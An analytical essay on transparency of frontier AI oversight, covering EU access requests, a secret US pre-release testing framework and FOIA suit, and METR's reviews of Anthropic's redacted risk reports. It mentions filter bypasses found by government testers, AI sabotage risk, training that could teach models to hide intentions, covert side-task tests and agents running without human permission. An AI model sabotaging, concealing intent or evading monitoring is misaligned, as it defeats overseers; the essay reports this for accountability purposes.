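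Two of the Commission's arguments would matter for AI. It claimed that wanting to scrutinise a platform's compliance with the law was a private interest, so there was no public interest to weigh. Anjinho reasonably rejected this, since the platform's risks affect millions of people. The Commission also claimed that it could not assess whether the report contained commercially sensitive information. That is hard to reconcile with its own AI rules from July 2026, which allow it to make that kind of judgment.

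Even so, someone asking for an AI model report would probably have a weaker case than the journalist did. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* explains that courts have accepted general presumptions against disclosure for merger and state aid files, which the law requires the Commission to keep secret and gives outsiders no right to see. Anjinho thought X's report was different mainly because the law required X to publish it. AI developers have to publish only summaries, and only in some circumstances. The July rules also let the company under investigation, but not outsiders, see the Commission's file. The requester's best argument would be that a report can't be entirely confidential if the Code expects the company to publish a summary of it.

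The Commission has also written its position into its own rules, adopting a list in December 2024 of document types that it presumes to be secret, including files under the Digital Services Act. In *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*, Privacy International objects that the Commission cited no case law for extending the presumption to those files. The environmental group ClientEarth challenged the rules in September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth taking European Commission to EU Court of Justice* (2025), and that case and a similar one were still pending in November 2025. If the rules survive, the Commission may well claim the same presumption for AI model reports.

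No request for a model report seems to have become public so far. A request about the drafting of the Code suggests that the process would be slow. In December 2025 a researcher, Mateus Carvalho, asked for lists of participants and for their submissions on systemic risk. The correspondence on AsktheEU, a website for such requests, shows that the Commission extended its deadline to 29 January and missed it. In February it asked Carvalho to narrow the request to 15 documents, although it held 427 submissions from one consultation alone. Carvalho objected that the limit was too low for research and had no specific basis in EU law. The Commission later sent three more replies, with 17 attachments in total. Delays like this are common. The Ombudsman told the Brussels Times that 70% of its inquiries into access requests to the Commission concern delay (The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at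 a crossroads*).

### Who checks the regulator

The case for the EU's approach is that a regulator can act on details that would be dangerous or costly to publish. Some evidence supports this. Charnock and colleagues recount that Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States non-public versions of the filters that screen for misuse. The testers found several ways past the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. The testers could hardly have found these weaknesses from a redacted public report. But the companies took part voluntarily, and neither group of testers could fine them, so developers may be more guarded with the AI Office.

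The argument against this arrangement is that nobody can check the regulator's work if only the regulator sees the evidence. If the documents behind the Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI had existed only in the AI Office's files, only the Office could have made the accusation. If it had disagreed or been too busy, the public would never have known there was a question. The X case gives some reason to worry about this. The Commission said it hadn't contested the information X withheld from the public, but it didn't share its assessment of the redactions, so the journalist couldn't tell whether it had examined them properly.

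The Code itself is easier to check because it is public. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into a complaint that the Code exempts companies from keeping some energy-use records that the Act requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). A member of the European Parliament made the complaint, apparently by comparing the two texts. Nobody outside the Commission can compare a company's model report with its public summary this way.

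For the largest developers, the European and Californian rules partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The Office could compare the redacted documents that a developer publishes for California with the much fuller versions it sends to Brussels, and see whether the redactions were necessary. It couldn't publish a redacted trade secret, but Article 78 lets the Commission share confidential information with non-EU regulators that have agreed to protect it. California's attorney general would be the obvious person to tell, though it is unclear whether a US state official would qualify.

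## The unpublished US framework for testing AI models

The EU keeps developers' model reports mostly confidential, but anyone can read the rules on what those reports must contain. In the summer of 2026, the US federal government set up a review of frontier models before release, and it has kept the rules secret too. A non-profit group sued to see them. On 30 October, the government told the group it had found 60 pages and would release none.

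### The order of 2 June

President Trump created the review in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

The final text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires officials to develop "a classified benchmarking process" to measure how good AI models are at hacking, and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying agency, decides which models qualify. Officials can share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

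The order also directs officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model counts as covered, and to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which get the model early so they can use it to protect critical infrastructure. The order doesn't describe this framework as classified, and it says it does not authorise any compulsory licence for new models.

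Ten days later the Commerce Department showed that it could restrict AI models without a licensing law. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government restored Mythos 5 to trusted partners before lifting the controls on 30 June. By September it had neither named those partners nor explained how it chose them, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). In late June OpenAI also agreed to limit its newest models to partners that officials had vetted. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary review therefore had some reason to think that refusing could harm its business.

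### What the government stopped publishing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had already completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models by May, according to the Miami Herald. In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* story based on unnamed sources, lists the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, among those officials. The pause reportedly came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

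CAISI's reports mostly contained scores and comparisons. In the last one before the pause, it estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked Cairncross to let CAISI keep publishing where possible, arguing that its findings on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped businesses avoid unsafe software.

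In July CAISI published two more reports, both on Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as a US model released four months earlier, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping write code to exploit software flaws. A week later, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with Britain's AI Security Institute, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best US models reached step 28.5. Testers also gave the models 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best US models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The report could help a criminal decide which kind of model to use, but it contains no working attack.

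CAISI's publication list on NIST's website shows one more assessment of a Chinese model since June, and none of an American model. The public can also comment on one of the centre's draft guidance documents until February 2027. So ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, overstates things in saying that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The list also suggests that most of the 40 evaluations had stayed private before anyone ordered a pause.

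A fair explanation for the difference is that anyone can download the weights of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 and repeat the tests, whereas US developers often give the government access to unreleased products. But it is also convenient for the government to publish the weaknesses of Chinese models and keep quiet about those of American ones.

CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This could affect disclosure as well as independence, because the government can more easily claim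 presidential communications privilege when the President's own staff run the tests.

### The framework and the companies that have read it

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been ready by the order's 60-day deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official wouldn't reveal what the framework contained or who had seen it, and added that its being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day White House staff went over the text with invited companies, including the AI chipmaker Nvidia. Only companies in the process would get the details, according to sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

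Leaks have given the public a rough outline of the framework. According to Protect Democracy's brief, which collects the press reports, it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer doesn't release. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the developer's employees face restrictions on using it.

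Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that officials wanted models that were nearly ready to launch, not early versions. The framework reportedly covers only models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Fortune that officials hadn't clearly defined either term. If so, even the companies at the meeting couldn't be sure which of their future models it would cover.

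### GOLD EAGLE

The June order also called for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House launched on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE. AI companies and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to stop participants from duplicating each other's scans, confirm that the flaws they find are real, decide which ones to fix first, and distribute the fixes. The White House didn't name the participants, publish the terms or cite a legal basis.

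A list of flaws that companies haven't fixed yet should not be public. GOLD EAGLE relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for its secrecy, and a senior official acknowledged that without the Act "this effort is fundamentally challenged". But Protect Democracy points out that the Act protects the companies that share information and doesn't authorise anyone to run a clearinghouse. The Act also doesn't mention AI, and commentators disagree about whether Congress should extend it to AI-assisted sharing.

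Protect Democracy argues that legislators and the public should see GOLD EAGLE's terms before Congress decides whether to renew the Act again. This seems right, because a hacker would gain little from knowing what a company had promised to do with the reports it receives.

### Sixty pages, all withheld

Protect Democracy is a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarianism in the United States. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it supports rigorous testing of frontier models but wants to know how officials decide which ones to approve. On 7 August it sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Bureau of Industry and Security. The request asks for the framework's text, GOLD EAGLE's terms,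 the companies involved in each, and the legal authority for both. It also asks the agencies to release whatever parts they can.

The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the judge to order all non-exempt records released by the end of the month. The two sides instead reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

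Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a news site's account of the 30 October letter and its Vaughn index, explains that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request on 15 September to four things: the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE that officials had given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The government withheld everything it found:

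| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1 (classified information), 3 (secrecy under another statute), 5 (internal papers) |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs about trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

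The index lists no terms for the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse. The companies may have joined without written terms, or an agency that Protect Democracy didn't sue may have the terms, such as the Department of Homeland Security or the Pentagon, which also helped launch the clearinghouse.

The government answered twelve weeks after the request, which is quick by FOIA standards. No court appears to have ruled on the exemptions by early December.

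### Can officials classify a text that companies have read?

The framework could be classified even though companies have seen it, since officials can share classified documents with company employees who have security clearances. The official's remark on 3 August implied that the framework was unclassified, but officials may have classified it later, perhaps even after the request. The classification would still have to meet the standards in Executive Order 13526, as the Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 1 explains.

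A judge could ask who classified the framework, when, and whether everyone who went over it on 4 August had a clearance. If some didn't, the government would have to explain why it was safe to show the text to them but not to the public. The letter warns of "grave damage to national security", which doesn't match any of that order's three levels of damage, though this may just be loose drafting.

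Some passages could still deserve classification, such as any that set out the hacking skills that make a model "covered" or describe how the government guards the models it borrows. But if Fortune's source is right that the definitions are vague, the text may contain no precise threshold to protect.

The government bases its Exemption 3 claim on the 2015 information-sharing Act, which protects technical information about cyber threats that companies share. It is hard to see how the Act covers rules that officials wrote for companies. The three labs' comments on the draft don't obviously fall under it either, because an opinion about a rule isn't technical information about a threat. Still, this claim could matter most, because Exemption 3 doesn't require officials to show that release would cause harm and may not oblige them to release even the harmless parts. If the court accepted the claim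 for the whole text, it wouldn't need to decide whether the framework was properly classified.

Exemption 5 mainly protects advice that officials give before a decision, and a finished framework is the decision. The government could reply that the framework wasn't finished, since *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) described the text that companies reviewed on 4 August as the current draft. That would contradict the official who had called it complete on 3 August. The exemption also exists to keep the government's discussions private, and here the government had included several companies in them.

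The letter's least convincing claim is that the government can't reasonably separate and release any part of these records. The June order is public and sets out the framework's purposes, the 30-day limit and the subjects its confidentiality rules must cover. A seven-page text that puts the order into effect almost certainly repeats some of this. The government could release those passages and black out any text that describes tests or security measures.

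### Customer lists and selection criteria

The government has a better case for withholding the messages about trusted partners. It argues that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that labs submitted for national security purposes. If a lab keeps its customers' names private, Exemption 4 probably covers them under *Argus Leader*.

But labs sometimes name early customers themselves. When Anthropic limited Mythos to selected companies in April, it said Amazon and Microsoft were among them. The judge in the *Washington Post*'s case about crash data wanted evidence of how each manufacturer treated its own information, and a judge could ask each lab for the same kind of evidence here.

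A customer list also doesn't show how officials chose from it. If a message gives the government's reasons for approving one bank and rejecting another, or sets its conditions on access, Exemption 4 shouldn't cover that part. The index describes the messages only as identifying partners, so they may contain no reasons. The criteria might then be in the framework, or officials might never have written them down. The earliest message is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were approving partners before they had finished the rules.

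The national security claim has some merit, because foreign spies could learn from a list of organisations with early access where they might steal a powerful hacking model. They might also learn which utilities hadn't been able to use the model to fix their systems. These dangers shrink once the model is on general release. Officials aren't supposed to send classified information by ordinary email, so a judge might want to know how these messages were sent. The 2015 Act seems to fit the list as poorly as it fits the framework, since a customer list is not technical information about a cyber threat.

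The government could keep the partners' names secret and still say how many it had approved, which industries they were in and whether any were foreign governments. None of this would identify a lab's customers, except perhaps in an industry with only one or two partners.

### A draft as the only legal authority

Exemption 5 fits the draft order well. Officials wrote the draft nine days before Trump signed the final version, and it includes discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on what the law allows. The draft might show, for example, why the review period shrank to 30 days from the 90 reportedly in an earlier version. Officials need some room to argue about such decisions in private.

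Strangely, though, the government offered this draft as its record of the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Both programmes started weeks later, and the final order cites only the President's general authority under the Constitution and the laws. A programme that companies can freely decline may not need much more authority than that. But an agency can tell the public which statute it relies on without revealing its lawyers' advice, and it could settle this part of the request in a sentence.

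### Secret tests and secret rules

Most of the good reasons for secrecy in this case concern models. Test questions, methods that got past a filter and unfixed software flaws could all help an attacker. Rules about who reviews a model, how long they have and how a company can object would help an attacker much less. Bank regulation makes a similar distinction, since FOIA's Exemption 8 can keep an examiner's report on a particular bank secret, but anyone can read the rules that banks have to follow. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation also uses banks as a comparison in its statement *White House to keep AI regulatory framework secret*, arguing that outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation.

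It is harder to decide whether to publish the threshold for covered models. The threshold is a rule, but publishing it would also show foreign governments which hacking skills worry the NSA. Keeping it from the public wouldn't stop developers from training models to score just below it, because officials would tell those developers the threshold anyway.

The White House has given little public explanation for keeping the whole framework secret. The June order doesn't require publication, and officials can argue that an invitation to a few companies isn't a regulation. That argument is weaker because the review also affects which banks and hospitals can use a new model to find their own weaknesses, and when. The invited companies may also hear about later changes to the rules before anyone else.

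Companies that have read the framework can plan for it by adding 30 days to a release schedule, building the secure environment in advance and deciding which employees will lose access during the review. A rival that wasn't invited would have to start later. Smaller and open-source developers fear that this will entrench the largest companies, according to Fortune. The advantage is probably greatest over companies that are close to building a covered model, and matters less to a small lab that is years away from one. The framework reportedly leaves out open models.

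Outsiders also have trouble doing their own work without seeing the rules. Protect Democracy notes in its complaint that independent evaluators can't tell whether the government tests for the kind of behaviour behind the Hugging Face hack, so they may duplicate its tests or leave gaps in testing. State legislators have to write AI laws without knowing what the federal review covers.

The group also worries about favouritism. In its request, it cites a newspaper report that Trump takes a close interest in how much companies donate, and suggests that money could influence which companies get better treatment. It offers no evidence that this has happened in the review. But while the criteria and partners stay secret, outsiders can't check whether the administration chose fairly, and the administration couldn't prove it if it had.

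Officials may well change the framework as they gain experience, and its early secrecy would matter less if they published a later version. But in a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026), the editor of the news site Tech Policy Press quotes an article warning that the process could "harden into the permanent structure of frontier AI governance". This worry seems reasonable, since companies that have already adapted to the rules have the least reason to ask for new ones.

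## Company risk reports whose redactions an outsider checks

In the lawsuit over the federal framework, a judge can read the withheld pages in private and decide whether the government's reasons justify withholding them. Nobody has that job for the risk reports that AI companies publish voluntarily, but since October 2025 Anthropic has let an outside group, METR, do part of it. Anthropic publishes a redacted report, and METR reads the full version and tells the public whether the redactions are justified and correctly marked, though it can't order Anthropic to restore a passage.

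### The pilot of October 2025

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the report as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

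Anthropic gave METR drafts of its sabotage risk report with and without the redactions and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether any redaction was relevant to a disagreement between METR and Anthropic.

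The redactions were fairly small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic said it made them to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that these reasons applied, and thought that publishing the passages would have done little or nothing for transparency or safety. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, which readers of a redacted document normally can't verify.

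METR did ask for one change, a public summary of some evidence that Anthropic had redacted. Anthropic had used this evidence to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, and between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods), but not the estimate itself. METR accepted this, although it considered these the only redactions that mattered to its assessment. METR couldn't directly verify the estimate, so it had to trust Anthropic, and the public had to trust METR's judgment without seeing the figure.

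METR's most useful discovery came from asking Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, not from checking the redactions. One assumption was that Anthropic hadn't penalised the model in training for what it wrote in its reasoning. Such penalties could teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers, and managed to interview only one employee to check them.

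### Five redactions and some private answers

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counts five redactions, four labelled as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought all five were reasonable, though it noted that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. METR also objected that one of the four "intellectual property" passages contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive, and said it would have added "operational security" to the public safety label.

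The label on a redaction can matter legally when the law requires the document. California lets a developer redact trade secrets, but not everything commercially sensitive, so the same redaction might go beyond what the law allows there. Only someone who had read the redacted passage could have noticed a problem with the label.

METR's check didn't cover information that Anthropic left out of the report altogether. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and METR didn't review whether the answers should have been public. Some answers led METR to drop or soften a criticism. For example, METR wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 had become more willing to help with AI safety research. It withdrew this criticism after Anthropic privately explained the cause, so readers can't see the explanation that satisfied METR.

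METR did publish some of what it learned this way. It reported that Anthropic's scan for training environments that reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the environments. Anthropic's staff had given those a basic check by hand. METR also disclosed methodological problems with a test of the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, which meant the model's true score was probably lower than Anthropic had reported.

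Private information also helped METR dispute one of Anthropic's main arguments, that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals because it closely resembled Opus 4.5. METR knew what had changed in scale and training, and thought the changes were too large for Opus 4.5's record to provide strong reassurance. Before publication, METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about these changes. Readers therefore got METR's opinion without the details behind it, which is still much better than having only Anthropic's opinion.

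### A section that didn't support its conclusion

In May METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the danger that AI could automate research and development. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the section did not give enough evidence to establish it.

Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on redactions this time, even though the report had a redacted appendix. The main problem was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed Opus 4.6 met its threshold, roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had initially given other answers, as Anthropic had disclosed elsewhere. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* adds that one of the five never directly answered the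 question, even after Anthropic followed up. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even a unanimous survey couldn't have shown that the risk was very low.

Checking the redactions wouldn't have caught the miscounted answer, because Anthropic had summarised the survey rather than redacting it. The three states' frontier AI laws have the same weakness, since they let developers publish summaries of their risk assessments.

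METR agreed that the risk was very low largely because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. In March, METR had also taken some comfort from several weeks of public use. This kind of evidence doesn't exist for a model that a company uses only internally, so reviewers depend much more on what the company shows them.

Anthropic planned to correct the survey result, as it had planned to revise the Opus 4.6 report after METR criticised it in March. Both times METR published reviews of both the original and the revised version, and recommended that readers use the review of the original. If METR published only the review of the revised version, a company could quietly fix its mistakes and the public would see only a clean report with a favourable review.

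### More access and more redaction

METR's agreements with Anthropic gave the company some control over METR's own text, and the terms have changed over time:

| Published | Subject | Anthropic's rights | Effect on METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot sabotage report | Review before publication | No changes |
| March 2026 | Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Redaction and veto | One criticism reworded |
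| May 2026 | Automated research section, February report | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment section, August report | Redaction and veto | No redactions, minor edits |
| 5 November 2026 | Pace of Anthropic's research | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the best evidence removed |

The lack of redactions on 20 October is less reassuring than it looks, because a company has less to redact when reviewers see fewer of its secrets. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight, and they didn't have the wider access that Anthropic has since promised to evaluators.

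METR saw far more for the November study. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR estimated a speedup of about two times, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

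Readers can check part of the reasoning. Scores on Anthropic's version of a public benchmark index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. For the redacted evidence, METR provided a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, which works rather like a Vaughn index. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure what it meant. The secrecy therefore does more harm, because other experts might have read the evidence differently.

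On the same day, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR could also compare the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording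 wasn't false, and the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the wording sounded more certain than the private version, which people who read only the public report couldn't have known.

### Four companies in one report

In May 2026 METR published its Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't make such an operation very hard to stop.

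Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved what METR could disclose about it. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. This gave METR more independence than it had in its reviews for Anthropic that spring, when the company had a veto.

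METR states that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. This statement is narrower than it seems, because METR noted a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. METR didn't note the removal of a number of interesting details that supported its main claims. In this respect the report was less transparent than the 2025 pilot, in which Anthropic marked every redaction.

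Companies could also ask METR to anonymize information, and METR tried to avoid obvious comparisons between companies. These practices may have persuaded companies to let METR publish more. But they also keep customers and legislators from learning which company has a problem, as with the unnamed utilities that broke grid security rules.

A company could leave the project silently until it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew because it didn't like METR's findings.

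### Four levels of publication

Reviewers also have to protect the confidential documents they receive. METR (2026) sorts such material into six levels of confidentiality and restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. Even so, METR reported two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

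A reviewer who works on the company's premises needs fewer copies. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. They set out four levels of publication for these on-site assessments:

1. The public learns nothing, not even that the assessment took place.
2. The evaluators announce that it took place, and give the developer's name, the purpose and the dates.
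3. They publish a summary of their main findings and recommendations, what access they had, and the limits of their work.
4. They publish a detailed report that also explains their methods, evidence and reasoning.

The developer gets the full findings at all four levels. Charnock and colleagues warn that the second level could create a false sense of security, because people may take it as a good sign that a review happened at all. At the third level, evaluators and developers may argue over what belongs in the summary. A developer might want to leave out a near miss because nobody got hurt, even if it revealed an important weakness.

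They recommend the fourth level, with reports at least quarterly. The developer could redact sensitive information on narrow grounds, but it couldn't redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a similar rule, with exceptions for information that is security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party.

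Existing practice falls short of this in different ways. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face hack at OpenAI and published a detailed report, but OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. For a September 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit, although METR signed off on the final text.

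The rule about unfavourable findings is good but would be hard to enforce, because it depends on the developer's motive. The US government's ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment has the same problem. A finding that a safeguard doesn't work is both unfavourable and security-sensitive, so a developer could cite security when it redacts the finding to avoid embarrassment. The best protection would be to publish the finding and redact only the details that would help an attacker.

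The rule also protects findings better than it protects evidence. Anthropic's November redactions probably wouldn't have broken the rule, since METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and Anthropic gave a commercial reason for removing the evidence. But readers could assess only part of METR's reasoning.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, under which the developer could block the findings but would still have to let the evaluators disclose the assessment's purpose and dates. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company could use it to stop the most damaging reports. They recommend a guarantee that developers can't block publication. They suggest that in exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety, evaluators could send a largely unredacted report to a government body. This would put the evidence in the confidential-to-government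 tier, though they concede that developers may not agree to it while assessments are voluntary.

### The developer's control over the reviewer

METR has no legal backing for its reviews, unlike the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028. The developer chooses who reviews it, decides how much access to give, and can end the arrangement. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the company's management, may ask for an external review of the August Risk Report. It hadn't done so when *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, recommended that it ask for one next time.

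METR doesn't depend on Anthropic for money. It took no payment for the November study, according to Bot Mutiny, and in August it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments. But METR gets free use of models from several developers for its research, and it couldn't write these reviews without their cooperation.

METR acknowledged in its May report that its need for good relationships with companies had influenced the silent exit option and made METR slower to challenge redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is reasonable, but METR's approval of a redaction is weaker evidence that the redaction was justified if METR was reluctant to object. A second reviewer that didn't need the company's goodwill could check a sample of METR's decisions to see whether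 reluctance had affected them.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

A reviewer also needs employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

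The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job includes talking to METR can still tell it more than company policy allows. A company won't let reviewers in unless it can enforce confidentiality. But employees who aren't sure what they may say will probably say less, whatever OpenAI intended. Charnock and colleagues had already warned that staff might censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions somewhere the evaluators couldn't see.

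On 22 October, after the dismissals, METR still published a study of OpenAI's internal monitoring. The study was based on three weeks of work by one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee, who may have finished that work before the dismissals.

Whistleblower law may not help much in a case like this. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report violations to the attorney general or a federal authority, and METR is neither. A developer could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing with the reviewer in writing on what employees may discuss, and by promising not to punish anyone who stays within those terms.

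## Sorting AI information into tiers: what the cases support

Employees can't know what they may tell a reviewer, and METR can't judge a redaction, without some idea of what ought to be secret. Five older disclosure regimes and four AI ones suggest an answer for most kinds of AI information. This is roughly how they sort information now:

| Regime | Anyone can read or request | Only the government gets | The government may never get |
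|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of information | Agency records that no exemption covers | Exempt records | Records that no agency holds |
| Nuclear plants | Reports of mishaps; a rough grade for security findings | Details of security measures | Copies of the industry's evaluations of its own plants |
| Critical infrastructure | General lessons from confidential audits | Reports of weaknesses and attacks; most names of utilities that broke grid security rules | Whatever companies don't volunteer |
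| Chemical plants | Accident history and emergency plans; worst-case estimates in a reading room | Approved trade secrets | Little that the law asks for |
| Classified information | Whatever officials release | Classified records | Most information that a company produces for itself |
| California, New York and Illinois | Redacted safety frameworks and model reports | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk | Redacted passages; full risk assessments |
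| European Union | Summaries, in some circumstances | Nearly complete frameworks, model reports and incident reports | Reports on models that never reach the EU market |
| US testing framework | Some results for Chinese models | The rules (shared with invited companies); most results for American models | Whatever developers don't volunteer |
| Company risk reports | A redacted report, sometimes with a reviewer's opinion | Nothing beyond what the law requires | Redacted passages, which a reviewer may read |

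### Where the regimes agree and differ

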